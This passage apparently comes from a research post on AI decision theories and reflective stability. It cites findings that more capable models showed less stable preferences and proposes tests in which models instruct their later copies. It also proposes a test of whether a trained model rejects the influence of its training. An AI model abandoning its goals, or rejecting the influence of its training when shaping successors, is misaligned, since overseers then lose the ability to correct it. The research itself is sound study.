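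The closest work concerns preferences rather than decision theories. In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) call a property of an AI reflectively stable if the AI would keep it when given the choice to modify itself. They worried that a model that gets better at abandoning failed plans might also start to reconsider its highest goals. In early tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, they found that greater capability was associated with less stable preferences. Both models are now far less capable than the best ones.

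A direct test could use the case of the January and June predictors. Experimenters would tell a model which weights each predictor has, let it write instructions for its later copies, and then run the copies with real rewards at stake. Instructions to take both boxes only from the January predictor would point to CDT, if the model didn't already know how its January version behaves. Instructions to take one box from each predictor would point to EDT or LDT. To tell those two apart, the experimenters could show the model its January version's record before it writes anything. An EDT model would then switch to taking both boxes from the January predictor, while an LDT model would still take one if it thought the January weights ran the same algorithm as it does.

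Such a test could not resemble the famous puzzles, because a model that recognises them may repeat what it has read. It would also need many wordings, because Kimi's answers changed a lot when a question mentioned LessWrong. One reader of the Kimi experiment proposed telling the trained model how it had come to favour CDT, to see whether it would reject that influence and return to its earlier view. If it did, the decision theory it gave its successor would depend on whether it learned about its training before or after the rewrite.
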